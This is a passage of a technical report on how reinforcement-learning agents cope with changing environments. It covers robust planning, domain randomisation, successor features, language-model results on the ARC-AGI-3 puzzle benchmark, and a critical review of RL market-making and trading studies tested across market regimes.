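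A robust policy gives up no return if the same action is best throughout the set. In the toy market, suppose the chance of a repeated move could be anything from 0.52 to 0.65. Holding after a rise makes money on average across that range, so the robust policy is the same as the ordinary one. If the set also includes 0.4, holding after a rise might lose money, and an agent that sees only yesterday's move cannot guarantee more than it would earn by holding cash.

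When there are many states, an algorithm can fill in a table of values with

V(s) = max_a min_{P in U(s,a)} E_P[ r + γV(s′) ].

This is the usual calculation with an extra minimum, which picks the worst transition probabilities separately for each state and action. Choosing them separately keeps the calculation manageable, but it can combine the worst parts of different environments into one that could never occur.

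Suppose that holding the asset in the toy market also pays a dividend of 0.1 a day, and that the market is in either the persistent or the reversing regime. In both, prices rise as often as they fall, so an agent that always holds earns 0.1 a day on average. But the formula assumes reversal after a rise and persistence after a fall, so in its calculation the price falls with probability 0.6 every day. Holding then appears to lose 0.1 a day on average, and the agent unnecessarily stays in cash.

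### Training in many environments

Domain randomisation needs a simulator with adjustable settings and a probability distribution over them. Before each training episode, the designer draws new settings, such as the friction of a robot's floor or the volatility of a simulated market. The agent learns one policy that maximises its average reward across episodes. Robotics researchers use the method to prepare simulation-trained policies for the real world.

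A policy without memory can only learn a compromise between its training environments. If a tenth of the simulated days are turbulent and the market maker cannot observe price volatility, it learns to carry five shares. In a toy market where price moves tend to continue in half the episodes and reverse in the other half, a policy without memory learns nothing useful, because yesterday's move alone isn't enough to tell which kind of episode it is in.

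An agent with memory can do better. A recurrent network, for example, carries a set of numbers h from one step to the next:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁),

where oₜ is the latest observation and aₜ₋₁ and rₜ₋₁ are the previous action and reward. The agent chooses its action from hₜ. Training sets the weights inside f, and the operator can then freeze them. Because h keeps changing, the agent can still change its behaviour. The frozen agents earlier in this report could not do this, as they responded only to the current state or a few recent frames.

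In the toy market, the agent needs to remember only one number, k, which is how many more repeats than reversals it has seen. If the two regimes are equally common in training and each lasts for a whole episode, the odds that the market is persistent are

1.5ᵏ to 1.

The agent should hold after a rise if k is positive and after a fall if k is negative. After 11 repeats or reversals, k has the right sign about 75 percent of the time, and the agent earns about 0.05 a day. After 51, k has the right sign about 93 percent of the time, and the agent earns about 0.086 a day, close to the maximum of 0.1.

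Such an agent learns to adapt only to the kinds of change in its training. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that in the usual version of this method, called meta-learning, the training tasks come from a stationary distribution, and the test tasks should come from roughly the same one. The agent therefore faces new tasks, but the kinds of task and how often each appears stay about the same.

How fast an agent adapts can depend, for instance, on whether the regime ever changed during a training episode. Suppose it never did, and the agent then faces a market that is persistent for 500 days before it flips. By then k is about 100, so the agent needs 100 more reversals than repeats to switch its estimate to the other regime, which takes about another 500 days. If the market had instead flipped with a probability of 0.001 a day in training, an ideal learner would never assign such a high probability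 to the persistent regime. Fifteen reversals in a row would be enough to switch its estimate, however long that regime had lasted.

Neither agent would cope with a market that kept moving up, up, down, down, although anyone who looked for the pattern could predict the price perfectly. Repeats and reversals would alternate, so k would stay close to its starting value and the agents would learn almost nothing about the price.

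Designers can add more patterns to the simulator, but the agent must then distinguish more possibilities and may need more data before it can act with confidence. Designers also can't add a pattern nobody has thought of. A network may generalise somewhat beyond its training environments, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

### Successor features

When only the reward changes, an agent's knowledge of what tends to follow each action is still correct. An ordinary Q-learner can't easily reuse that knowledge because its table combines what will happen with how much that is worth, while successor features represent the two separately.

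The method starts from a reward that is a weighted sum of features, r = φ·w, the form used in the previous section. For each state and action, the agent learns the discounted total of each feature that it can expect under its policy:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ],

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the feature values at successive steps. Multiplying these totals by the reward weights gives the value estimate:

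Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a)·w.

The agent can learn ψ much as a Q-learner learns values, with features in place of rewards. It learns w by fitting the rewards it receives to the features.

In the toy market, let the first feature be the day's price gain from holding and the second be 1 on each day the agent holds. The weights start at 1 and 0, and γ is 0.9. The agent holds after a rise and stays in cash after a fall. This table gives the feature totals for its two choices after a rise, and the value of each choice before and after the exchange introduces a charge of 0.3 a day.

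| Action today | Expected price gain | Expected days held | Value without charge | Value with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1.12 | 5.61 | 1.12 | −0.56 |
| Cash | 0.92 | 4.61 | 0.92 | −0.46 |

If the reward includes the charge, the agent can work out the new weights in two days. Holding now earns 0.7 on a rise and −1.3 on a fall, so the weights must be 1 and −0.3. With these weights, cash is immediately the better choice. A Q-learner would have to correct its table through repeated updates.

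Even in this simple case, the method works only if the agent was already counting the days it held the asset before the charge was introduced. The totals also assume that the agent returns to its old policy tomorrow, so cash appears to be worth −0.46, although staying in cash forever is worth 0. The agent still chooses correctly here, but in a larger problem the best policy for the new reward may lead to states that the old policy rarely visited. The agent would then have to relearn its totals, or store totals for several policies and choose among them.

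The method offers no such shortcut when transitions change. If the market switches to reversal, the weights are still 1 and 0, but the expected price gain from holding after a rise under the old policy falls from 1.12 to −1.08. The agent has to relearn that total from experience, just as a Q-learner has to relearn its values.

### Fast and slow copies

Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, tested a way to make this relearning more reliable when transitions drift. Their agent keeps several copies of the network weights that compute ψ, arranged in a chain. Ordinary training changes only the first copy. After each training step, every copy also moves towards its neighbours:

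θₖ ← θₖ + ηₖ [ gₖ₋₁(θₖ₋₁ − θₖ) + gₖ(θₖ₊₁ − θₖ) ].

Here θₖ holds the weights of copy k, ηₖ sets how fast that copy changes, and gₖ is the strength of its link to the next one. The first copy has only one neighbour, and the last also decays slowly towards zero. Later copies change more slowly because they have smaller η and weaker links.

Suppose a weight is 1 in the fast copy and 0 in the slow one. If the fast copy closes a tenth of the gap and the slow copy closes a hundredth, the weights become 0.9 and 0.01. So a brief disturbance barely affects the slow copy, which pulls the fast one back, while a lasting change eventually moves both.

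The researchers used two kinds of simulated environment. In one, an agent walked through four rooms towards coloured boxes, and the floor was slippery, so a random action sometimes replaced the one it chose. The probability of slipping rose and fell in a noisy wave. The reward also changed, because the good and bad boxes swapped roles between tasks. In the other, four simulated bodies learned to walk or run while their mass changed every ten episodes.

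Chua and colleagues compared methods that protect earlier learning with methods that give part of the network new random weights. The protective methods did better in both environments, and the chain of copies with successor features did best. Six or nine copies worked better than three. Making the other networks larger was not enough to match the chain's results.

These results seem to conflict with the benefits of resets described earlier, but friction in the Slippery Ant experiment jumped to a new random value, while the mass here drifted. Liu and Mou found that networks keep their plasticity longer under gradual change, so resets may have had less to repair. One of the two reset methods also reset the last layer only once, halfway through training.

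The researchers conclude that instability hurts agents more than lost plasticity does when the environment drifts. But they measured performance rather than plasticity itself, and averaged over only five runs. A mass that moves in waves also returns to earlier values, which favours agents that remember them. However, they found that the chain still helped successor features when the drift did not follow a regular cycle.

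When mass changes were 25 percent of the largest the simulator could handle, applying the chain to ordinary Q-values worked best. Successor features did better when the changes were larger. The bodies' reward never changed, so this advantage can't come from quickly updating the reward weights. Chua and colleagues cite earlier evidence that successor features suffer less when new learning interferes with old, but these experiments do not show that this explains the advantage.

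Each extra copy in the chain also adds computation. The method works with plain gradient descent but can become unstable with Adam.

### Forecasting the next environment

If an environment has been changing in one direction, an agent may be able to prepare for where it is going. Amii's *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, a summary from a Canadian AI institute, describes a method that combines counterfactual reasoning with curve-fitting. The agent needs a record of its past episodes, including how likely it was to take each action. It then proceeds as follows:

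1. It estimates what a candidate policy would have earned in each past episode.
2. It fits a curve to these estimates and extends it to future episodes.
3. It adjusts the policy to raise the forecast, and repeats.

This lets the agent find a policy for the near future without a model of how the environment changes. Amii reports that the method worked on problems based on real applications.

The counterfactual step usually relies on reweighting. Suppose an agent held the asset after only 10 percent of falls. To estimate what it would have earned by always holding after a fall, it can count the reward from each of those holds ten times and ignore the days it spent in cash. This gives the right answer on average, but the estimate uses only a tenth of the data. If a result depends on three such decisions in a row, the weights multiply, so a single lucky sequence can count 1,000 times.

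Suppose the chance of a repeated move in the toy market falls steadily from 0.60 in the first month to 0.52 in the fifth. Holding after a rise then earns 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 a day. The average, 0.06, still looks good, but extending a straight line through the five figures gives a forecast of 0 for the sixth month and −0.02 for the seventh. The same calculation for holding after a fall gives +0.02 for the seventh month, so the agent can switch just as the old policy starts to lose money.

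Real monthly results would be much noisier. With 21 trading days in a month, chance alone would give the policy's average daily earnings a standard deviation of about 0.15, more than seven times the monthly change. The agent would need about 14 months of data for the trend to reach twice its standard error. Noise also affects a forecast more than an average. If the agent fits a line to five points and extends it to the sixth, the forecast has 5.5 times the error variance of the five points' average.

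The choice of curve matters more the further ahead the agent looks. By month 32, the straight line predicts a loss of 0.52 a day from holding after a rise, but the policy can't lose more than 0.50, because it holds on only half of all days. The method fails completely when a sudden flip comes with no sign of it in the earlier results, because the agent extends the old trend into a market where it no longer applies.

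### General-purpose models and unfamiliar rules

Language models now provide the most striking evidence that an agent can adapt without changing its weights. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation tests this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games. At each step, the model receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, and it gets no intermediate rewards, so it has to explore, work out what its actions do, infer what counts as success, and plan. A score of 100 percent means that it completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline, which comes from people playing for the first time.

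When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, according to a rescoring in April. Zeng and colleagues give the best launch score as 0.51 percent and report that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78 percent in July. Later that month, ARC Prize reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the model scored 30.16 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

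That last figure comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes observations to the model and carries information from one move to the next. The Standard harness lets the model keep notes of its choice. Astra scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed even higher scores, with GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent. It also listed the September GPT-6 family at 99.95 percent, far above Astra's Standard score, so the new figures probably come from the Provider Adapter harness too and should not be compared directly with 62.7 percent. Other recent models remained far behind. Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's earlier test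 with static puzzles, but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

Memory evidently accounts for much of the difference between harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when it could keep its reasoning between moves and compress its history. Zeng and colleagues used a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. They report scores of about 99 percent with two Claude models and 95 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol, also on the public games. ARC Prize has not verified these scores, and Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games and kept the better result.

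A harness can also supply too much of the solution. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent in a familiar environment with a hand-crafted harness and 0 percent in an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill came from people who already knew the game. Astra's results are harder to explain this way, because ARC Prize used a general harness and tested it on games that are not fully public. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize observed that Astra represented the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them.

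Developers train such models on large amounts of text and then partly by reinforcement learning, so the models' scores are strong evidence against the claim that an agent trained on rewards set in advance cannot learn new rules. The models do not receive their score while they play, so they have to adapt using their memory of the game. The recurrent agent in the toy market adapts in the same way, but with far narrower training.

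The scores don't show how much of this ability comes from reinforcement learning, or whether a small network trained on one task, like the Atari agents, would adapt in the same way. The Decoder considers reinforcement learning and specially labelled data plausible causes of Claude Opus 5's improvement, but Anthropic has not explained the gain.

The games are also much more predictable than a market. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize's organisers stress that closed, deterministic puzzles do not capture the complexity of the real world. In a deterministic game, a model can often learn what an action does by trying it once. If the toy market always repeated or always reversed its last move, an agent could tell which from two days of prices. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, an agent that has seen 51 repeats or reversals still gets the regime wrong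 about 7 percent of the time, however well it reasons.

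## Tests of reinforcement-learning traders across market conditions

Researchers usually test a trading agent with a backtest, in which they train it on one stretch of past market data and run it on another. If market conditions changed between the two periods, the result shows how well the trained policy performs under the new conditions. Researchers also use simulated markets, where they can impose a change and repeat it thousands of times. In most of these tests the agent stops learning before the test begins, so the results don't show how fast it would recover if it kept learning.

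### Four shares before and during the pandemic

Chen and colleagues, whose reward for market makers was described earlier, tested learned policies on four US shares. Apple and Tesla trade heavily, while McCormick, a spice maker, and Twilio, a software company, trade much less. In 2019, traders placed about 43 market orders per minute to buy Apple shares (orders to buy at once at the best available price) and fewer than three per minute to buy McCormick shares. Tesla and Twilio share prices were roughly twice as volatile as those of the other two.

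All the agents trained on 144 trading days of 2019. For the first test, the researchers used another 48 days of that year to choose settings and 48 more to test the agents. For the second, they used the 48 days up to 28 February 2020 to choose settings and tested the agents on the 48 days from 1 March, when the Covid-19 pandemic hit markets. Once a minute, each agent decided how far from the mid-price to quote and how much of the incoming order flow to accept.

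One baseline was a formula that Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov published in 2008. It centres the market maker's quotes on

S − Iγσ²(T − t),

where S is the mid-price, I is inventory, γ is risk aversion, σ is price volatility and T − t is the time left. With a mid-price of 100, an inventory of five, γ at 0.1, and σ and the remaining time both at 1, the quotes centre on 99.50. The lower prices attract buyers and put off sellers, so the inventory tends to shrink.

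The table gives each policy's Sharpe ratio (average profit divided by the standard deviation of profit), with the average profit in brackets. The two "robust" learners plan for errors in their own forecasts. Chen and colleagues tuned one for profit on the validation days and the other for Sharpe ratio.

| Share and test | Formula | Ordinary learner | Robust, chosen for profit | Robust, chosen for Sharpe ratio |
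|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple 2019 | 0.50 (2) | 0.58 (197) | 1.52 (221) | 1.40 (175) |
| Tesla 2019 | 2.01 (2) | 1.56 (3,298) | 1.39 (3,239) | 4.74 (693) |
| McCormick 2019 | 0.13 (0) | −0.66 (−94) | −0.64 (−29) | −0.64 (−29) |
| Twilio 2019 | −0.28 (−1) | −0.03 (−10) | 0.32 (73) | 0.50 (54) |
| Apple 2020 | 0.33 (0) | 1.87 (419) | 4.55 (468) | 5.52 (207) |
| Tesla 2020 | 0.43 (13) | 1.57 (1,394) | 2.41 (1,547) | 3.95 (1,067) |
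| McCormick 2020 | −0.72 (−1) | −0.73 (−669) | −0.74 (−610) | −0.79 (−721) |
| Twilio 2020 | −0.48 (−2) | −0.08 (−74) | 0.43 (92) | −0.27 (−152) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the learners did much better than the formula in most cases. The results support this for Apple, and for Tesla in 2020, but the formula had the higher Sharpe ratio for Tesla in 2019 and for McCormick in both years, though only barely in 2020. The formula's profits and losses were tiny throughout, which suggests that it hardly traded. A rule like that is easy to beat in a busy share, but it loses so little that it is hard to beat in a share where every learner loses money.

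The ordinary learner still worked in heavily traded stocks during the pandemic, even though its policy came from 2019. In Apple, its average profit doubled and its Sharpe ratio tripled. Apple's 2020 test period had many more trades and wider gaps between buying and selling prices than the weeks before it, and both help a market maker. In Tesla, the average profit fell by more than half, but the Sharpe ratio stayed the same. In McCormick, the loss grew sevenfold. A large change in the market can therefore help, hurt or hardly affect a frozen policy, depending on how the policy makes money.

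### Planning for errors in the forecast

The robust learner uses a version of the max-min objective from the previous section. A neural network forecasts the next minute's returns, orders and prices. The agent then imagines small departures from the forecast and scores each action by

−λε − λδ log E[ exp(−G/(λδ)) ],

averaged over the forecasts. Here G is the reward plus the discounted value of what follows, ε sets how far the market may depart from the forecast, and δ sets how widely the imagined departures spread. Training adjusts λ, a positive number, to make the score as high as possible.

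The second term lies between the average and the worst case of G. Suppose G is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If λδ is 10, the term is about −0.05, close to the average of 0. If λδ is 0.1, it is about −0.93, close to the worst outcome of −1.

In the researchers' tests, δ changed the agents' behaviour much more than ε did. With real data, the robust agents quoted almost the same prices as the ordinary learner but for smaller quantities, which they cut further in risky conditions and near the close. In practice, the method mostly limits how much the agent trades. It does not detect unfamiliar markets, because ε stays the same whatever the agent observes. Chen and colleagues suggest updating the set of possible markets with new data, but they have not tested this.

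The robust agent chosen for profit earned more or lost less than the ordinary learner in seven of the eight tests. The one chosen for its Sharpe ratio improved that ratio in all four tests on Apple and Tesla but reduced profit in all four, including by 79 percent on Tesla in 2019.

The paper's warning that too much robustness can hurt in illiquid markets rests on less evidence. In 2019, both robust agents improved results in McCormick and Twilio shares. In 2020, one of them turned Twilio's average loss of 74 into a profit of 92, while the other doubled the loss. McCormick's results hardly differed that year. The warning is plausible, since an agent that quotes for less in a thinly traded share may not find anyone to take its inventory. But the figures mainly show that results in illiquid markets depend heavily on the choice of settings.

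Three of the 16 policies that Chen and colleagues chose on validation data did worse than the ordinary learner on average profit, Sharpe ratio and largest loss from a peak: one in Tesla in 2019, and one each in McCormick and Twilio in 2020. This contradicts their statement that the chosen settings beat the ordinary learner in every share and period.

Their claim that robustness becomes more valuable in a crisis is also doubtful. They compare Apple's best robust Sharpe ratio in 2019, 1.52, with its best in 2020, 5.52. But the settings behind the two figures were chosen in different ways, and the ordinary learner improved by a similar factor. If we use the robust agent chosen for its Sharpe ratio in both years, its advantage over the ordinary learner grew from 141 to 195 percent for Apple but shrank from 204 to 152 percent for Tesla.

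The researchers' simulations favour robustness more clearly. They built a simulated market from Apple's data, trained agents only in its normal state, and then changed one market condition at a time. The robust agent chosen for its Sharpe ratio beat the ordinary learner on that measure by 23 percent in the normal market and by 22 to 82 percent in the altered ones. The gains were largest when buyers or sellers predominated. With too many sellers, the ordinary learner ended the day holding 125 shares on average and the robust one 53. Robustness usually reduced profit only slightly, but the reduction was 10 percent when quotes became less likely to fill.

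These simulations are a poor guide to the size of the effect in real markets. The ordinary learner's Sharpe ratio was 38 in the simulated Apple market but 0.58 on real Apple data from 2019. The simulated shortage of orders was also mild, with nearly 13 market buy orders per minute at midday, about five times McCormick's average.

### When order flow becomes one-sided

The simulated imbalances matter because imbalances are common in real markets. A fund that wants a large position often splits its purchase into many small orders, so buy orders can outnumber sell orders for some time. A market maker who keeps filling them ends up owing shares while the price rises.

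The cost of this depends on how long the imbalance lasts. Suppose 70 percent of market orders are buys and the market maker takes the other side of every one. Its inventory falls by 0.4 shares per order on average, so after 15 orders it owes six shares. If the imbalance ends there, the next one may be toward selling and bring those shares back. If its limit is eight shares, the market maker reaches it after 20 orders. In an imbalance of 240 orders, it spends most of the time at the limit while the price moves against it.

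Moret and Lillo (2026), in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, tested a reinforcement-learning market maker in a simulated order book, the exchange's list of outstanding orders. Simulated traders place and cancel orders at random, and each market order is a buy with probability p. The simulator tracks every order's place in the queue. The learner trained with p at 0.5 and could hold or owe at most eight units. It was compared with an extension of the Avellaneda–Stoikov formula.

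With balanced orders (p = 0.5), the learner earned more than the formula for the same amount of risk. At other fixed values of p, the formula lost money on average when p was below about 0.42 or above about 0.58. The learner stayed profitable between about 0.40 and 0.60, only a slightly wider range.

Moret and Lillo then let p change between regimes, drawing each value uniformly from 0.2 to 0.8, so about two thirds of regimes fell outside the learner's profitable range. When regimes lasted 15 market orders on average, the formula roughly broke even, because imbalances tended to cancel before inventory built up. Its losses grew as the average length rose towards 240 orders. The learner's profit also fell steadily as regimes lengthened and eventually became a loss. A stronger penalty on inventory reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

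### A market maker that infers the regime

Moret and Lillo trained a second learner in the changing market and gave it estimates of how one-sided orders are in the current regime and how long that regime has lasted. The estimates come from a Bayesian change-point filter, which tracks every possible starting point for the current regime and counts the buys and sells since each one. When a new market order arrives, the filter gives more weight to starting points whose counts predicted it, and also allows for the possibility that a new regime has just begun. Unlike the simple CUSUM test described earlier, the filter doesn't require the new regime's probabilities in advance.

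The learner also receives a measure of how exposed its own quotes are. For instance, a buy quote at the front of its queue is more exposed than one behind ten other orders because it is likely to fill next.

The table gives results from 100 simulated episodes with regimes averaging 60 market orders. Profits are percentages of what the first learner earned when orders were balanced.

| Training | Test | Average profit | Standard deviation |
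|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced orders | Balanced orders | 100% | 10% |
| Balanced orders | Changing regimes | −39% | 34% |
| Changing regimes, with the extra inputs | Changing regimes | 37% | 11% |

The second learner recovered 76 of the 139 percentage points that the first lost. It rarely reached its inventory limit. Its weights were frozen during the test, so it adapted only through its inputs, as the recurrent agent in the previous section did.

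The experiment doesn't show which part of the new design helped. The second learner had different training data, two new kinds of input and twice as many training episodes, and it gave much more weight to distant rewards. A version with the same training but without the filter would have shown how much inferring the regime contributes. The comparison with balanced orders also doesn't measure what was achievable. An agent that knew each regime's p from the start might have earned more than 37 percent, or even more than 100 percent, since one-sided orders make prices partly predictable.

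The second learner did generalise to regimes of other lengths. It had trained on regimes averaging 60 orders and stayed profitable at every average length from 15 to 240. Its profit fell by 6 percent when the average length varied unpredictably from one regime to the next, and by 16 percent when successive regimes also tended to have the same direction.

The researchers then trained the agent further, returning more often to the order sequences in which it had done badly. This raised average profit by about 14 percent in the first of these harder tests and 17 percent in the second, and reduced its variation by a quarter. Part of the improvement came from the extra practice alone. Concentrating on the sequences with poor results added 9 and 7 percent compared with the same amount of training on randomly chosen sequences, but this comparison used a single training run. The practice sequences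 came from the same two families as the tests, so these gains do not show that the agent can handle a new kind of change.

### News signals and a tariff shock

Traders can also look for signs of change outside the order book. *When Valid Signals Fail* (Yang, 2026) used a language model to read each day's news and company filings and score them for each share on sentiment, importance, novelty and whether the reports conflicted. A PPO agent used these scores and past prices to trade the shares of 20 large US companies and an index fund. Other versions of the agent received measures of the wider economy, either instead of the scores or alongside them. These included government bond yields, the extra interest that risky companies pay, and the VIX, an index of expected price volatility.

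The agents trained on data from 2023 and 2024. Yang tested them on the first half of 2025, when US tariffs unsettled markets, and on the calmer second half. The table shows Sharpe ratios averaged over five training runs.

| Inputs besides prices | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| News | −0.41 | 1.00 |
| Economy | −0.01 | 1.10 |
| News and economy | −0.27 | 1.04 |

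News appeared to hurt performance during the shock and help afterwards, but Yang reports no statistically significant difference between trading with news and trading on prices alone. Holding the index fund throughout the second half gave a Sharpe ratio of 1.76, higher than any agent's.

Yang's explanation is that a signal can stay valid while the policy that uses it fails. This is possible because researchers score such signals by ranking the shares by the signal each day, ranking them again by their returns over the next five days, and correlating the two rankings. The score compares shares only with each other, so a fall in the whole market does not affect it.

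Suppose a signal ranks share A above share B. In a calm week, A gains 1.5 percent and B gains 0.5 percent. In a crash week, A loses 4.5 percent and B loses 5.5 percent. The ranking is correct in both weeks, but an agent that has learned to buy the top-ranked share gains 1.5 percent in the first and loses 4.5 percent in the second. To profit in both, it would have to buy A and sell B short. It could also avoid the loss by learning when to stay out of the market.

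It is less clear that this happened in 2025. In the training years, the average correlations were small: 0.040 for conflicting reports, 0.029 for importance and 0.016 for sentiment. The larger values in Yang's text, such as 0.233, are these averages divided by the standard deviation of the daily correlations. For 2025, Yang reports scores only for January, which were used to choose the best of six prompts for the language model, and for February, when the chosen prompt's score was negative. The signal may therefore have stopped working before the agent used it in the shock.

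Economic measures are the same for all shares on a given day, so an agent cannot use them to rank shares, but it can use them to decide when to hold less. Yang calls this a "regime brake". In the first half of 2025, the brake did not improve the average result, though returns varied only about half as much between training runs. Yang's claim that the agent gives economic inputs 58 percent of its decision weight is based on a separate prediction model, which does not show what the agent relied on.

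### Market makers that keep learning

All of these agents had stopped learning before testing began. In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, Fernández Vicente (2025) examines ways for a market maker to keep learning without forgetting what it already knows. The work uses a simulated exchange where the number of rival market makers can change.

The simplest way is to freeze the network's early layers, which tend to hold general knowledge, and train only the later ones. A second way, data rehearsal, mixes old experience into the new training data. The third, elastic weight consolidation, lets every weight change but penalises changes to important ones. It minimises

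L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ∗)²,

where L_new is the loss on new data, θᵢ∗ is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one weight was 1, and the new loss is ½(θ − 3)², which is lowest at 3. If λF is 1, the weight moves to 2. If λF is 9, it moves only to 1.2.

All three methods slow new learning to protect old knowledge, which is worthwhile only if old conditions return.

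Fernández Vicente's own proposal keeps the networks frozen and learns only which one to use. Market makers first train separately against zero, one, five or seven rivals. The system then repeats these steps:

1. Each stored policy trades for a short test period.
2. The policy with the highest reward gains a success, and the others gain a failure.
3. All past successes and failures shrink by a factor γ, so that recent tests count most.
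4. Until the next test, policies with better records trade for longer.

Choosing γ involves the same tradeoff as choosing a learner's step size. Suppose one of two policies has won every test for a long time. Under the thesis's formulas, if γ is 0.9, that policy's estimated chance of being the better one is 91 percent. If the market then changes and the other policy starts winning, it needs seven tests to overtake the first. With γ at 0.4, a value Fernández Vicente uses in one experiment, it needs only one test, but even a policy that always wins then gets an estimate of only 62.5 percent.

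The tests also cost money, because with four stored policies, three quarters of each test period goes to policies that are not the best for current conditions. If none of the four suits the new market, the system can only choose the least bad one.

The choice between a frozen agent and one that keeps learning depends largely on how long regimes last. In 2019, 60 market orders for Apple's shares took about 40 seconds to arrive. A network can hardly retrain in that time, so an agent facing Moret and Lillo's regimes has to recognise them from its inputs. A change like the one in March 2020 lasts long enough for retraining, but Chen and colleagues did not compare their frozen agents with ones that kept learning.

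More information about market conditions doesn't always help. Fernández Vicente also gave some market makers moving averages of the price to help them detect trends. They did no better than the others and behaved more erratically, even after three times as much training. One likely reason is that a market maker that holds each position only briefly has little use for trends.

### Few regimes and many attempts

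How much a backtest shows about adaptation depends more on the number of market changes it contains than on the number of trading days. Chen and colleagues tested their agents on four shares, but the same pandemic hit all four. Yang's test contains one shock and one recovery. Each episode in Moret and Lillo's simulator has about 55 regimes, so 100 episodes contain thousands. Their averages are therefore far more precise, but only for the kinds of regime they programmed.

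A short test also leaves a lot to luck. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly

√(252/n),

where n is the number of trading days in the test and 252 is the number in a year. For 120 days, it is about 1.4. This is much larger than any difference between Yang's agents in the same half-year. The comparison between agents is somewhat more reliable than that, since they traded on the same days and partly shared their luck. But repeating the training five times does not solve the problem. It measures how much results vary between training runs, while all five runs still face the same 120 days of prices.

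Luck becomes more misleading when researchers try many strategies and report the best. If 20 strategies have no skill and their results are independent, the best will have, on average, a Sharpe ratio about 1.9 standard errors above zero. In a 120-day test, that is an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 2.7, which would impress most investors.

Even a single strategy can do well by luck in some training runs, because training starts from random weights. Yang tested the effect of trading costs with one training run of the agent that saw only prices. At the standard cost, that run had a Sharpe ratio of 1.16 in the first half of 2025, while the agent's average over five runs was 0.01. A researcher who trained the agent only once might have reported that it did very well in the tariff shock.

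The usual safeguard is to choose settings on one period and test on another, as Chen and colleagues did. This works only if researchers also decide in advance which results to report. Chen and colleagues chose two robust agents for each test, and when trading Twilio in 2020, one made money and the other lost money.

### Trades that never happened

A backtest has to guess which of the agent's orders would have found a buyer or seller. In the study of the four shares, the chance that a quote fills depends only on its distance from the mid-price. Past prices do not respond to the agent's trades, although the researchers subtract a cost for selling off any inventory left at the end of the day. For I shares and a daily volume of V, that cost is proportional to

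σ |I| √(|I|/V).

Ten times as many shares therefore cost about 32 times as much to sell. Under the same rule, a profitable backtest may not scale up. Suppose a strategy earns 100 a day before accounting for its effect on prices, and that effect costs 10. At ten times the size, it earns 1,000 and the cost is about 316. At 100 times the size, it earns 10,000 and the cost is also 10,000, so it makes no profit. A backtest that ignored the effect on prices would have shown a profit of 10,000.

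Moret and Lillo's simulator handles this better, because the agent's orders join a queue and change the order book. But the reported profits leave out fees and the cost of closing the final position. The simulated traders also act at random, so they never learn to exploit the market maker or copy it. Neither study can show what would happen if many firms ran similar learners, which was the danger in August 2007.

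Trading with real money would settle some of these questions, but none of these four studies involved it. Naja and colleagues studied agents that placed some real orders, but those agents did not learn from rewards.

### Hindsight

Some backtests also give the agent information that nobody had at the time. A researcher might look at the whole price history, label each month "calm" or "crisis", and then train one policy for each label. In a test with those labels, the agent switches policy on the day the regime changes.

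In the toy market with 100-day regimes, a trader who knows each regime from its first day earns 10 per regime, while one who needs 40 days to detect each flip earns 2. Labels that use later data would therefore make the strategy look five times as profitable as it is. Moret and Lillo's filter avoids this because it uses only past orders.

Language models can introduce hindsight in a less visible way. Yang gave the model only the news available on each day, which would normally prevent this. But the model was a version of Qwen3 from July 2025, so its training text may have described what happened to these companies in 2023 and 2024. If that information influenced its signals, they would have looked better in the trading agent's training years than they could in live use, and the agent would have learned to rely on them too much. That could also explain why news worsened the agent's results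 in early 2025. The second half of 2025 is a better test because the model's training text could not have covered events after its release.
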